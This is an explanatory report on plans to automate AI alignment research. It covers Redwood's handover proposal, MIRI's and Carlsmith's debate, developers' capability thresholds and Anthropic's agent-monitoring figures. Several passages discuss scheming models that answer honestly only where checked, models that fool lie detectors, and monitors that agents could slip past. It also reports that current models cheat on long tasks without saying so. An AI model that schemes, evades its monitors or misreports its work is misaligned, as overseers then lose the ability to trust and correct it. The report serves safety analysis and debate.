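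Bowkis and colleagues give an argument about what could go wrong, but they do not measure how often it would. They suggest ways to find out. One team could ask an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers, and another team could try to find them with AI help. Researchers could also give non-experts a task that experts can judge reliably, then see which kinds of AI assistance bring the non-experts' answers closest to the experts'.

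They also propose having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people would have time to check. A second agent would try to predict the original conclusions from these studies alone, and more accurate predictions would earn a higher score. This would reduce the amount of evidence to combine, but it would not correct a faulty assumption behind the original research, since a good summary would repeat that assumption.

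### When success has a score

One reply to Bowkis et al. is that some alignment tasks do have objective measures. The agents that Anthropic and Chen et al. tested raised their scores without having to persuade a human reviewer that their methods worked. A developer could automate much useful work this way, such as finding a training method that makes a model less sycophantic.

Someone would still have to judge whether a better score meant that the next model was safe. Chen and colleagues say their results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise, and that their benchmarks are only proxies for how a model will behave in use. They did not test whether the improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks. They checked for side effects only in mathematics, college-level knowledge and following instructions, so a method could have damaged other abilities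 without them noticing.

Joe Carlsmith gives a broader reply in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), arguing that much experimental alignment research resembles normal science, which people have a fairly good record of evaluating. Reviewers can repeat an experiment or look for other explanations even when there is no single score. Bowkis and colleagues accept that this works well in physics, where researchers can easily test many hypotheses, but think it works less well in fields such as psychology. The disagreement is therefore about how much of a safety assessment can rest on experiments that people know how to check. Carlsmith himself thinks other kinds of alignment research may be especially hard to evaluate.

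Human review is also likely to become less useful as models improve. In *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment*, Irving expects a "phase shift" when models surpass human intelligence. Until then, people can usually tell whether a model's work is good and correct its mistakes. After the shift, models will increasingly determine the feedback that trains their successors. Experiments with today's agents can show how well people review work they understand, but they provide much less evidence about what happens after the shift.

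### What other governments are doing

Canada's AI Safety Institute has supported the Alignment Project since its launch, and Australia's institute joined in February 2026. Both therefore help fund alignment research, including work on scalable oversight, but this does not mean that either plans to use automated researchers.

The project's published list of funders does not include the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation or the institutes of Singapore and Japan. The American and Singaporean institutes have worked with Microsoft on evaluating AI. Evaluators could help check an automated researcher before a developer relied on it, but they would need tests designed for that purpose. A test of whether a model can help someone build a weapon, for example, would not show whether the model omits failed experiments from its reports.

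## What do nonprofit research organizations plan, and why do some object?

Redwood Research, which studies the risks of misaligned AI, is working out how people could hand almost all safety work to AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety organizations, thinks developers should not count on AI to solve alignment. Other groups have narrower aims. Transluce builds investigator agents, which look for unwanted behaviour in other models, and METR measures how much AI speeds up research. FAR.AI and LASR Labs have "early-stage schemes" to automate their own projects, according to the researcher David Demitri Africa, who gives no details.

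### Automating the routine work now

Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming. In *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* (2025), a personal post rather than a statement of Apollo's plans, he argues that safety researchers should not wait for more capable AI before they start automating their work. He distinguishes "pipeline automation", in which AI carries out a procedure that people designed, from "research automation", in which AI also comes up with the ideas. In April 2025, he thought many pipelines were ready for automation but was much more sceptical about automating research.

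Hobbhahn's most detailed example is building tests. Agents would construct complex situations for testing a model, while people decided which dangers to look for. Later, the agents would decide that too. He imagines a million such situations, with agents improving them around the clock. Other agents would attack models to find their weaknesses, or behave badly on purpose in a contest that trains an AI monitor to catch bad behaviour. He thinks a developer with the right set-up could spend over $1 million on such a contest and keep getting better monitors.

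Hobbhahn suggested that specialised agents might be able to build and maintain millions of good tests at least one generation before AI could automate AI research. OpenAI's later figures make this look optimistic, since its agents still failed or needed help with most of their work on such environments. However, these were general coding agents, not the specialised ones he had in mind.

He expects other fields to be harder to automate. In interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, he thinks agents could soon try small variations on a known method, but developing a completely new approach would be harder to automate than most capabilities research. He expects similar difficulty in scalable oversight, because it lacks ideas more than it lacks people to run experiments. This complicates any plan to automate alignment research, since people need better oversight to check the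 automated researchers' work.

Hobbhahn describes research automation in stages. At first, AI can complete well-defined half-hour projects, and its ideas are mostly useless. It then manages four-hour projects, and later projects of eight hours or more. In the last stage, it works for months on loosely defined projects and has ideas as good as a top researcher's. He gives no dates, but he wants people to prepare by writing up projects that agents could take on and finding measures of success that are hard to game.

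He also wants developers to have safety procedures ready before each new model arrives. Developers would first check that the model wasn't hiding its abilities, then test whether they could trust it to monitor other models, and only then use it. The order matters because developers need to know how readily a model recognises a test before they rely on its other results.

Hobbhahn outlines a hypothetical budget for a new organization built around one of these ideas. Of a $2.5 million grant, $1 million would pay for staff, $1.1 million for computing during development, and $400,000 for a final series of runs, each costing twice as much as the one before, up to $200,000 for a single run. The funder would pay for larger runs if safety improved predictably with spending; otherwise, the organization would close or try again. This approach would work only for problems where someone can measure the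 improvement.

A researcher who was trying to raise money for such an organization replied in the comments that the necessary software could take more than two years to set up. He thought outside groups could use several million dollars' worth of extra computing power. Another commenter suggested that people who want to do this work might be better off joining a developer, which already has the models and the computing power.

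### When would Redwood hand over the work?

Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026), by its chief scientist Ryan Greenblatt, goes much further than automating procedures. By "deferring", Greenblatt means letting AI do nearly all the work of building and aligning its successors, dealing with outside dangers such as rival AI projects, and making strategic decisions. People would still decide long-term questions of values, such as how to govern the world. The handover could be partial at first, with people keeping the tasks they do better than AI.

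Greenblatt sets no date. He wants the handover to happen when AI is only slightly more capable than it needs to be to automate safety work, which he puts at roughly the level of top human experts. More capable AI would be harder to oversee and more likely to scheme. It would also work faster, but he thinks this would save little time because people would be the bottleneck.

For example, suppose people need three months to prepare the handover, and the AI then has to do work that would take people 20 months. An AI 20 times as fast as people would finish that work in a month, and one 500 times as fast would finish it in about a day. The faster, riskier AI would reduce the total only from about four months to about three.

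Before the handover, the AI would have to be free of scheming and accept correction from the people in charge. It would also have to do good work on questions where nobody can check the answer, and keep doing so through the equivalent of decades of human research. Greenblatt proposes to rule out scheming and other causes of misleading test results, build tests of the AI's judgement and alignment, and then improve the AI until it does well on them, without simply training it to pass.

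Greenblatt hopes that even an imperfect AI, if it were aligned and wise enough, would make its successor more so, and that each generation would improve on the last. He is fairly confident that something like this is possible but does not know how good the first AI would have to be.

Safety work would also slow the AI down. If reaching the next level of capability takes a month, and making sure the new system is safe takes twice as much work with the same computing power, the project needs three months. A less careful rival could overtake it in that time. The AI might gain time by negotiating with rivals or promoting new policies. Greenblatt guesses that, after a good start, a lead of perhaps a month would give AI more than a 90% chance of managing the risks.

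This guess depends heavily on the good start. Greenblatt mostly assumes that developers have already dealt with scheming, which he calls a large part of the difficulty. He also says that a rushed handover "poses huge risks" and is probably the best option only if developers have very little time. He thinks buying more time would be far better. In Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, he describes the companies' fear that humanity will get "left in the dust" unless AI does safety work.

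Writers on Redwood Research's blog have also discussed ways to get more time. In November 2026, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield considered how to define "capabilities activities" so that laws or voluntary agreements could limit the computing power companies use for them. Such a limit could leave companies free to use AI for alignment, if regulators could distinguish the two kinds of work.

### MIRI's objection

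MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and its president, Nate Soares, call for collective action to stop anyone from building superhuman AI, as AI Frontiers explains in a summary of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement, they argue against asking AI to solve alignment:

1. Solving alignment probably requires a much deeper understanding of intelligence, on which scientists have made little progress in seventy years. An AI that could provide it would be smart enough to be dangerous, strategic and deceptive.
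2. The problem is so hard that people would be very unlikely to tell the AI's correct solutions from its incorrect ones.
3. If the AI were misaligned, it could take advantage of this by proposing a solution that was really a trap.

The plan is then circular, because developers can't use the AI's solution to alignment until they trust the AI, and they can't trust it until they have a solution. They also may not get a second attempt. Yudkowsky wrote in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that "failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal".

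Joe Carlsmith's essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* came out five months before the book but answers many of the same arguments. Carlsmith, a philosopher, was then a senior adviser at Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety research, and has since joined Anthropic. He thinks there is "a real shot" at automating alignment research safely, but also that failure is worryingly plausible.

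### Does a useful AI have to be dangerous?

Carlsmith wants to build an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product) before a superintelligence. The term, which he bases on Jan Leike's writing, means an AI that can safely do alignment research at least as well as top human experts. An aligned superintelligence would meet that definition, so an alignment MVP can't be harder to build, and it is probably much easier. Many fast copies of the MVP could then work on aligning a superintelligence.

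This answers the first part of MIRI's objection only if research at the level of human experts is enough. Yudkowsky and Soares think the problem requires a breakthrough that human experts have not come close to making. Carlsmith accepts that even unlimited expert-level work might not be enough, in which case the world would have to give up on superintelligence or find ways to enhance human researchers.

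An AI capable of expert-level alignment research could also be dangerous already. Carlsmith expects any AI that could escape human control to be capable of such research, so useful AI should arrive no later than dangerous AI. But the two could arrive at the same time, which would leave developers no safe period in which to use the AI for research.

An AI that is able to cause harm will not necessarily try to. Carlsmith has sometimes encountered the view that any AI capable of serious science would scheme, because it would need long-term goals and an understanding of its own situation. He replies that a research field can have a long-term goal without each worker sharing it. An agent looking for the cause of a failed experiment, for example, needs to care only about that experiment. His argument is a good defence of limited research tasks but less useful for Redwood's handover, where AI would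 also set the strategy.

In 2025, Carlsmith thought it quite unlikely that current models were scheming, and expected the first automated researchers, if they arrived soon, to resemble those models. Greenblatt reported in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) that models often cheated on very difficult, long-running tasks and did not make this clear in their outputs. A developer therefore cannot assume that an automated researcher is honest just because it isn't seeking power. The cheating does not show that models are scheming, since a model can cheat without any long-term plan.

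### Can people check the answers?

People can often check an answer they could not have found. If an AI gives the two prime factors of a large number, anyone with a computer can multiply them, and the check works however clever or dishonest the AI is. Carlsmith uses this example but thinks checks this reliable are rare. A superintelligence might be able to build a solar cell that passed every ordinary test and still did not work. Engineers trust those tests partly because they know people made the cell.

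Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that people can check alignment research. They argue that researchers have failed to tell good plans from bad ones, even with years to think and nobody trying to deceive them. Carlsmith quotes a similar complaint from Yudkowsky, who said that people had spent ten years arguing over whether to believe him or Paul Christiano. He saw little hope that people who couldn't settle a dispute between two honest humans could judge an AI that might be lying.

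Carlsmith takes this seriously for what he calls conceptual research, where people evaluate an idea mainly by thinking and arguing about it. He is more hopeful about experiments. Researchers can inspect every part of a model and repeat an experiment quickly, whereas neuroscientists have limited access to a living brain. Deep ideas can also be testable. Einstein's theory of relativity changed how physicists understood space and time, and they could check it against observations.

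His plan is therefore to automate the experiments and use them to find better ways of checking conceptual work. He suggests several experiments of this kind:

- Keep recent results in string theory out of an AI's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can reproduce them with the AI's help.
- Plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see whether AI assistance helps people find them.
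- Train an AI only on data up to a certain date and test its forecasts of what happened next.

These experiments have known answers, or at least answers that experts agree on, so researchers could use them to learn which kinds of assistance work. It is less certain that AI could run the whole research programme. Chen and colleagues, whose agents did well on benchmarks, count scalable oversight among the alignment tasks that are hard to supervise, and Hobbhahn expects it to be hard to automate. Moving from experiments to conceptual work therefore depends on scalable oversight, which may itself need a lot of conceptual work.

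Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that developers can build an alignment MVP without major advances that nobody can test. He compares this to automating physics, which might not require the developers to make discoveries in physics themselves. But he thinks people would need to make a partly conceptual judgement when they combined all the evidence into a safety case. Bowkis and colleagues warn that this judgement could go wrong even if the AI isn't scheming.

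One commenter on Hobbhahn's post argued that automating experiments could make things worse if conceptual work falls behind, because it would probably set off recursive self-improvement before anyone had a theoretical framework that could hold up to superintelligence.

### What if the AI wants to mislead people?

Knowing how someone works can make up for not being able to check everything they produce. Carlsmith gives the example of a detective who believes a suspect's alibi because it is detailed and consistent, and the suspect probably couldn't have invented it. If the suspect were superintelligent, the same alibi would be much weaker evidence.

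For AI, developers could get this kind of evidence by studying how a model behaves as tasks get harder. Suppose they can check physics problems at difficulty levels one and two but not three. They can train the model on level one and see whether it stays reliable on level two. If it does, that is some evidence that it will be reliable on level three. But a scheming model could answer honestly on the levels people can check and lie on level three.

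Carlsmith sees three ways around this. The first useful models might not scheme, developers might detect and prevent scheming, or developers might use a scheming model only for work they can check very thoroughly. He finds the last option scary and thinks it should be temporary at most. He acknowledges that science's good record of catching errors comes from fields that rarely had to deal with deliberate sabotage. He also acknowledges that a scheming model could withhold its best ideas.

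Yudkowsky and Soares add that catching an AI's bad plans does not make it produce good ones. Developers could keep asking for new plans until they got one they could not find a flaw in. If only one plan in 100 is sound, and reviewers approve every sound plan but miss the flaws in 5% of the others, they will approve about five flawed plans for each sound one.

Carlsmith replies that it depends on how developers use their checks. If they train a model against a lie detector, the model may learn to fool the detector. If they keep the detector out of training and use it only to test the finished model, the model has much less opportunity to learn this. Still, developers who keep training new models until one passes may select one that lies without being detected.

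He also accepts that nobody can safely test whether a superintelligence would take over the world if it had a real chance, but he says people often make good predictions about situations they have not seen. For example, before he hands his friend Bob a knife, he can be confident that Bob won't stab him. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI to be less predictable than Bob. They compare it to humans, whose appetites led them to eat healthily on the savannah but now lead them to eat Oreos. An AI that behaves well in training might likewise behave very differently once it has new options.

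Even clear warnings might not help. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a young AI that tells its developers it will betray them when it matures. In their scenario, the company blames alarmist writing in the training data and trains the AI to give more agreeable answers. Greenblatt similarly worries that developers might irrationally deploy models they know are scheming.

Carlsmith says he has no "fancy responses" to the danger that companies will spend too little time, money and computing power on alignment, a problem that better research methods would not solve. Like MIRI, he supports slowing AI development. But he thinks it would be unwise to rely on a global pause long enough for people to solve alignment without AI's help, and this is one of his main reasons for wanting to automate alignment research.

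## Why do developers treat automated AI research as both a danger and a help?

An AI agent that can make a model more capable can usually also help check whether the model is safe, because both jobs consist largely of writing code, running experiments and analysing results. For example, an agent might be able to change the mix of data a model learns from, train a small version and work out why its behaviour changed. A researcher could tell that agent to find the mix that gives the best coding scores or the mix that makes the model lie least.

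OpenAI describes its everyday research as a process that includes both improving models and checking them for misaligned behaviour. Researchers design an improvement, write tests, build the software to try it at scale, catch bugs and misaligned behaviour during training, and add what works to the main training run. A failure at any of these steps can hold up the rest. OpenAI says it is automating this work partly because automated research could help it solve alignment and build defences against increasingly capable AI. It adds that these benefits don't necessarily mean it should pursue rapid recursive self-improvement.

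Developers worry that agents will speed up the rest of AI research more than they speed up alignment. Fortune (2026) reports that some people hope self-improving AI will find new ways to make models follow human intentions, while many safety experts fear it would improve faster than people's ability to control it. OpenAI's frontier safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*, states that self-improvement could unlock "helpful capabilities faster" and also create "new challenges for human control".

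Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), version 3.0, gives three reasons to worry about models that accelerate AI progress. Such a model may be better at undermining human control. A company may be tempted to deploy it more widely because it is useful, which increases the risk. An outsider who misused it could build other powerful models unsafely.

The first two reasons apply to safety research as well. An agent that studies alignment needs access to models, training code and computing power, and a misaligned agent would need much the same access to tamper with its successor.

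### The thresholds

Developers deal with the danger mainly through capability thresholds. METR's December 2025 comparison of twelve companies' policies lists automated AI research, biological weapons and cyberattacks as the three most common threats. Meta had no threshold for automated AI research then, but added one in April 2026. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) keeps both AI research thresholds from version 3.0.

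| Developer | Threshold | What crossing it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Use of the model has led to AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" | A safety case and strong protection against theft |
| Google DeepMind, automation | The model can "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" that improves capabilities, at a similar cost | A safety case and even stronger protection |
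| OpenAI, High | The model helps as much as giving every researcher a skilled engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Safeguards before release, and security controls during development |
| OpenAI, Critical | One sign is that each model generation arrives five times as fast, for several months | Safeguards during development too |
| Meta | The model does the work of a "senior research engineer", or AI progress accelerates substantially | A safety case and further analysis of the risk |
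| Amazon | Automated AI research and development | "Appropriate safeguards" |

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also has a threshold for acceleration. According to the forum post *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, Anthropic sets it at a doubling of the rate of progress, compared with OpenAI's fivefold increase. If AI tripled the rate of progress at both companies, Anthropic would have passed its threshold, but OpenAI would not yet have seen this sign of a Critical model.

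OpenAI's High threshold is much lower, since a model can be a very good assistant without changing the pace of the whole field. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says this is low enough because models below the threshold "aren't scary in this category".

Google DeepMind's automation threshold covers only teams that work on capabilities, so a model that could replace only safety researchers would not reach it. Such a model is hard to imagine, because the two jobs have much in common and capabilities research is much easier to score. The threshold also has a cost condition, which matters more in practice. A model that could replace a team, but only at ten times the team's cost, would stay below the threshold until it became cheaper. A company could still run that model on its most important projects, so the threshold might come too late.

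### How a company would know

For most dangerous capabilities, a developer has to worry that outsiders will get more out of a model than its own testers did. Google DeepMind thinks AI research is different because it doesn't expect anyone else to put significantly more effort into machine learning research than it does. It can therefore use its own rate of progress, along with tests of the model, as evidence of what the model can do.

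Shah and Farquhar say their team at Google DeepMind also helped develop the method behind Epoch AI's capabilities index, mainly to detect whether AI progress was accelerating. But the framework does not specify how large an acceleration counts as "substantial", so Google DeepMind would still have to decide when it had crossed the threshold, even with a perfect index.

Meta uses two stages. A model reaches the first if it can consistently complete software engineering tasks that would take an experienced person at least two hours. Meta then gives it realistic research tasks to see whether it can do a senior research engineer's job. Meta also suggests a test for acceleration:

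- Models saturate a benchmark, meaning they score so highly that it stops being informative, within six months of its release.
- This happens with at least two of the latest benchmarks in the same field, released within 18 months.
- The pattern appears in several fields, such as mathematics and scientific knowledge.

Meta's test is more specific than Google DeepMind's wording, and outsiders could check much of it. However, models can also quickly reach high scores on a benchmark because its designers made it too easy, or because developers bought more chips. The test would detect rapid progress without showing that AI research agents had caused it. That may be acceptable for Meta, because its scenario is that new capabilities appear faster than the company can evaluate them. If each evaluation takes six weeks and a significantly different model arrives every three, Meta falls further behind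 with every model, whether people or AI agents did the research.

The forum critique makes three objections to OpenAI's fivefold test. The first is that the test comes too late, because it allows about three years' worth of progress before OpenAI has to react. For example, seven months at five times the old speed would produce 35 months of progress. The second is that OpenAI has not defined a generation of improvement or how many months "several" means. The third is that OpenAI evaluates itself. In the safety report for GPT-5.5, self-improvement was the only tracked category without an outside evaluator.

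The first objection applies to any threshold based on acceleration that has already happened, including Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's, though a lower multiple would trigger a response sooner. Tests of what a model can do by itself could give earlier warning. The critique suggests halting when an independent body finds that a model can complete, half the time, tasks that would take a person two months. This threshold would be clearer, but someone would have to build and validate a large set of two-month tasks, and a model might start to transform research before it could do them.

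People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports another measure, which OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed in December 2026. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of shared thresholds, which would be set partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If companies used the same text, they could compare perplexity more easily than their internal research. But perplexity measures general ability, so a company could automate a lot of research with a model below the threshold if it built better tools around the model.

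### What happens after a model crosses the line

Theft is one of the main concerns. Google DeepMind reasons that someone with a model that automates AI research, and enough computing power, could quickly reach capabilities far beyond those covered by its other thresholds. It therefore recommends "exceptional security" for such a model, even if this substantially hinders innovation. For a model that has only accelerated research, it recommends a lower level of security, because it expects the acceleration to come from whole systems of models and working methods, which a thief would not get by stealing one model.

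The framework lets Google DeepMind accept a lower level of security if, for example, it matches what other companies use for similar models. If every company applied that rule, poor security at one could be used to justify poor security at the rest. Google DeepMind partly recognises this, and says the whole field would have to adopt the highest level of protection.

The rules for using a model inside the company matter more for automated alignment research. Version 3.0 required a review before "large scale" internal use. Version 3.1 requires one before "high-risk" internal use and gives automating machine learning research as an example. This is an improvement, because even a few agents could do serious damage if they had access to a training system. The example does not exclude safety research, so Google DeepMind would presumably have to review an automated alignment researcher once the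 underlying model had crossed a threshold. The company can keep developing the model without completing that review.

Version 3.1 also adds an earlier threshold, for models with enough stealth and situational awareness that Google DeepMind cannot rule out that they would significantly undermine human control. A model that reaches it needs periodic risk assessments, which include its high-risk uses inside the company. This could bring some research agents under review before they have accelerated any research.

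OpenAI requires safeguards during development once a model is Critical, whether or not it plans to release the model. Its 2025 framework did not yet specify those safeguards, according to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. By August 2026, OpenAI was revising the framework again (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*), so its thresholds may change.

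OpenAI has meanwhile tightened its safety practices. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes new safety cases and a requirement for stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. OpenAI trains its frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the training environment. It says these requirements slow its releases.

Meta, by contrast, has loosened one restriction. Its 2025 framework required the company to "stop" development of models at its critical risk level. The 2026 version lets development continue if Meta has put safeguards in place and checked that they reduce the risk to a moderate level or lower. This change may benefit alignment, because a strict stop would have prevented Meta from using such a model to work on its own safeguards. It also makes continued development depend on Meta's judgement of those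 safeguards.

METR found conditions for halting deployment in Amazon's policy but did not list Amazon among the companies with conditions for halting development. This gap is significant for automated research because a company can use an unreleased model to build its successor.

None of these thresholds forbids using a capable model for safety research, but they don't particularly encourage it either. Meta's treatment of cyberattacks shows what encouragement might look like. When a model becomes good at finding security flaws, Meta promises to study whether the model helps attackers or defenders more, and to consider giving defenders special access. It makes no similar promise to give safety researchers priority when a model becomes good at AI research.

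### Where models stand now

In April 2025, OpenAI judged its o3 and o4-mini models to be below High for self-improvement. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released at that level. Google's October 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. These findings are compatible because a model can reach OpenAI's High threshold by being a good assistant, while Google DeepMind's threshold requires a change in the overall rate of progress.

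Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had found no sustained doubling of progress attributable to AI. This required estimating how fast its models would have improved without AI assistance, which nobody can observe directly. More computing power, more staff and better data also speed up progress. If a company's progress doubled after it bought twice as many chips and gave its researchers AI agents, it would be hard to tell how much the agents had contributed.

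METR estimates that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI assistance. That is uncomfortably close to Anthropic's threshold of two. But the estimate covers only clearly defined tasks, on which AI tends to improve fastest, so it may overstate overall progress. Anthropic has good reason to keep checking, though the estimate is only weak evidence that it has already crossed the threshold.

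These findings describe how much AI helps research in general. A company's agents could do a great deal of useful alignment work, or almost none, whether or not the company had crossed a threshold.

### Dividing up the agents

Suppose a company has 100 researchers, 10 of them working on safety and 90 on capabilities. Its agents do 310 days of work each working day, the same ratio of agents to people that OpenAI reported for August. Assume for now that a day of an agent's work is worth a day of a person's. The company then gets 410 days of work each working day, and has to decide how to divide the agents' 310 between safety and capabilities.

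| Share of agents' time for safety | Days of safety work | Days of capabilities work | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | 10 | 90 | 1 to 9 |
| 10%, matching the share of staff | 41 | 369 | 1 to 9 |
| 40% | 134 | 276 | About 1 to 2 |

With the 10% share, safety researchers get more than four times as much done, but capabilities research speeds up by the same factor, so the next model arrives sooner.

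Suppose that model needs 22,500 days of capabilities work, which would take the 90 people 250 working days without agents. The safety researchers would do 2,500 days of work in that time. With agents shared in proportion, the model is ready in 61 working days. The safety team still does 2,500 days of work, but it has far less time to notice problems in use or to discuss the results with people outside the company.

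If the agents spend 40% of their time on safety, the model takes about 82 working days to build, and the safety team does about 10,900 days of work in that time. The company waits roughly one month longer and gets more than four times as much safety work. It still builds the model three times as fast as it would without agents.

The assumption that an agent's day equals a person's is the weakest part of this example, because OpenAI's figure measures only running time. Agents may also be less useful for alignment, where success is harder to define. If they were a quarter as useful for safety as for capabilities, sharing them in proportion would give the equivalent of about 18 days of safety work and 369 of capabilities work. That ratio of 1 to 21 would leave safety further behind than before automation. To return to 1 to 9, the company would have to give safety about 31% of the agents' time.

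People's time is another constraint. If 40% of the agents' work went to safety, each of the ten safety researchers would have to supervise more than 12 days of agents' work every day, compared with about two for each capabilities researcher. Safety work probably needs more careful checking, so safety researchers should have less to supervise. If the company moved 20 people from capabilities to safety, each safety researcher would supervise about four days of agents' work, and the overall ratio of safety to capabilities work, including people's own work, would improve to 154 to 256. OpenAI makes the related point that, in research generally, as agents take over some tasks, the tasks they do badly take up more of people's time and limit progress.

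The example also leaves out that experiments compete for limited computing power and that some projects advance both safety and capabilities. RLHF, for instance, made models better at following instructions, which was a step towards alignment and also made them much more useful as products. A company could meet a 40% target by relabelling work it already wanted to do, so a meaningful promise would need to define what counts as safety work.

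These complications change the numbers, but for any plausible numbers, whether automation helps safety research catch up depends largely on how a company divides its agents between safety and capabilities work. If it divides them as it already divides its staff, better agents alone do not change the ratio between the two.

No developer appears to have a current public commitment to give alignment a fixed share of its agents or computing power. OpenAI came closest with its 2023 promise of 20%, which ended when the team meant to receive that share was disbanded. OpenAI expanded its safety and alignment work in 2026 but has not promised to maintain a particular share. Meta's and Google DeepMind's frameworks don't set one either.

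OpenAI does use a lot of computing power for one kind of safety work, monitoring. Constantin reports that the company's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead. That sounds similar to the amount in its old promise, but this computing power is used to watch agents at work, including agents that improve capabilities. The overhead would grow with capabilities research even if nobody did any more research on alignment.

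A fixed share has disadvantages too. If agents are still bad at alignment research, giving them 40% of the computing power could produce thousands of experiments that nobody has time to read, and a company might reasonably prefer to hire more people first. The company could instead promise a minimum share that rises as agents get better at safety work, and publish how it measures their improvement. That promise would be harder to keep, because it would take the most computing power away from capabilities research just when agents had become most valuable there.

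## Whose plan is the most specific?

Anthropic is a useful point of comparison for the other developers' plans because it has tested AI directly on alignment research and publishes figures on how much of its research AI already does. But its research posts and essays give no date for handing alignment work over to AI.

### What Anthropic expects from Claude

Anthropic wants to automate alignment research partly because it has too few people to do it. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the technical report by Wen, Qiu and colleagues on the trial with nine copies of Claude, says that they have many more promising directions than researchers to pursue them. The company also expects safety research to fall behind if AI speeds up only the rest of AI development.

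In Anthropic's experiments so far, Claude searches for better training methods while people choose the problem and the measure of success. Anthropic says it "might want Claude to directly align its stronger successors" once Claude is better at alignment research than the best human researchers, without giving a date or committing to it.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay from June 2026, comes closest to giving a date. If the current trend continues, AI could in 2027 manage tasks that take a person weeks. Anthropic labels the later stage, in which AI builds its own successors, only "20XX?". According to The Decoder, the company thinks AI is on course to make its staff far more productive while people still set the direction. It is least certain about alignment if AI takes over setting the direction too.

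Anthropic is more precise about the present. Its R&D Automation Index rates research tasks on a scale developed by Epoch AI, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

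Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* explains that Anthropic's own models made these ratings, using Slack messages and other internal records. The models may overrate work done by systems like themselves, and outsiders cannot read the records to check. But a steady bias could not easily produce a rise from 1% to 26%, so the rise is better evidence than the exact level. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports that other developers could reproduce the index and have third parties validate it. The index covers research in general, so they would need to publish a separate figure for alignment.

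Anthropic has also measured how much of its computing power goes to safety. In one week in July, safety work used about 6% of the computing power for the company's AI research and development, and about 12% of the share used for research that AI was driving, as Raj reports in *AI is now building AI*. Anthropic considers these estimates conservative and points out that some safety research needs expertise more than chips. It is less clear what the estimates include, because Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, describes the computing as going to safety monitoring, which is not the same as alignment research.

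In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action before it took effect and blocked about one decision in 47,000, or more than 21,000 over the month. A second system reviewed the agents' work afterwards and flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reached a person. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* puts the flagged share at one or two transcripts per 1,000, so roughly one transcript in every one to two million reached a person.

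Researchers presumably also read some of their own agents' work, but The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic. A misleading report on an alignment experiment could easily fall outside the week's 50 most serious cases, because it would not look like an attack.

### The August 2026 experiment

Anthropic's best evidence that Claude can do alignment research comes from Chen and colleagues' work on ten known failures. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent did the following:

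1. It read a survey of earlier research and a leaderboard of the methods tried so far.
2. It chose a method and described it in a short paper. The harness froze the paper before any results came in, so the agent could not invent a justification afterwards.
3. It submitted its code to an AI monitor for approval.
4. It trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
5. It sent the model to a separate program for scoring, and the result went to a forum that all five agents could read.

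For each failure, the agents tried to improve results on three to five public benchmarks. As in Anthropic's earlier trial, each method was scored by the share of a gap it closed, in this case the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect result.

Chen and colleagues combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together before taking a root. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would have an ordinary average of 53% but a geometric mean of zero, so an agent could not succeed by exploiting one easy benchmark. The precaution was sensible because, in a separate test, methods developed on a single benchmark did not carry over to others.

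The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. Models trained with them also did better than the untrained models on benchmarks that the agents had never seen, and the methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs. Proposals from six of the 28 human researchers, who had up to eight hours each, closed 20% on average.

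Those two figures exaggerate the agents' lead because they compare the agents' best methods with the average human one. Anthropic also reports in its summary that Claude's best method for deception performed 20% better than the best human proposal. Depending on how Anthropic calculated this, the best human proposal closed roughly 60–70% of the gap.

Chen and colleagues do not consider even this a direct comparison. The human researchers submitted an idea once and never saw how it performed, whereas the agents tried about 150 methods and kept the best. On three of the seven failures for which people proposed methods, no human idea scored above zero without harming the model's general abilities. A researcher who had seen that result might have fixed the problem on a second attempt.

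Picking the best of many attempts also inflates the score. If 150 methods were equally good and random noise in the scoring had a standard deviation of three points, the highest score would be about eight points too high on average. Chen and colleagues instead take the experiment as support for a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods and people refine what the agents find.

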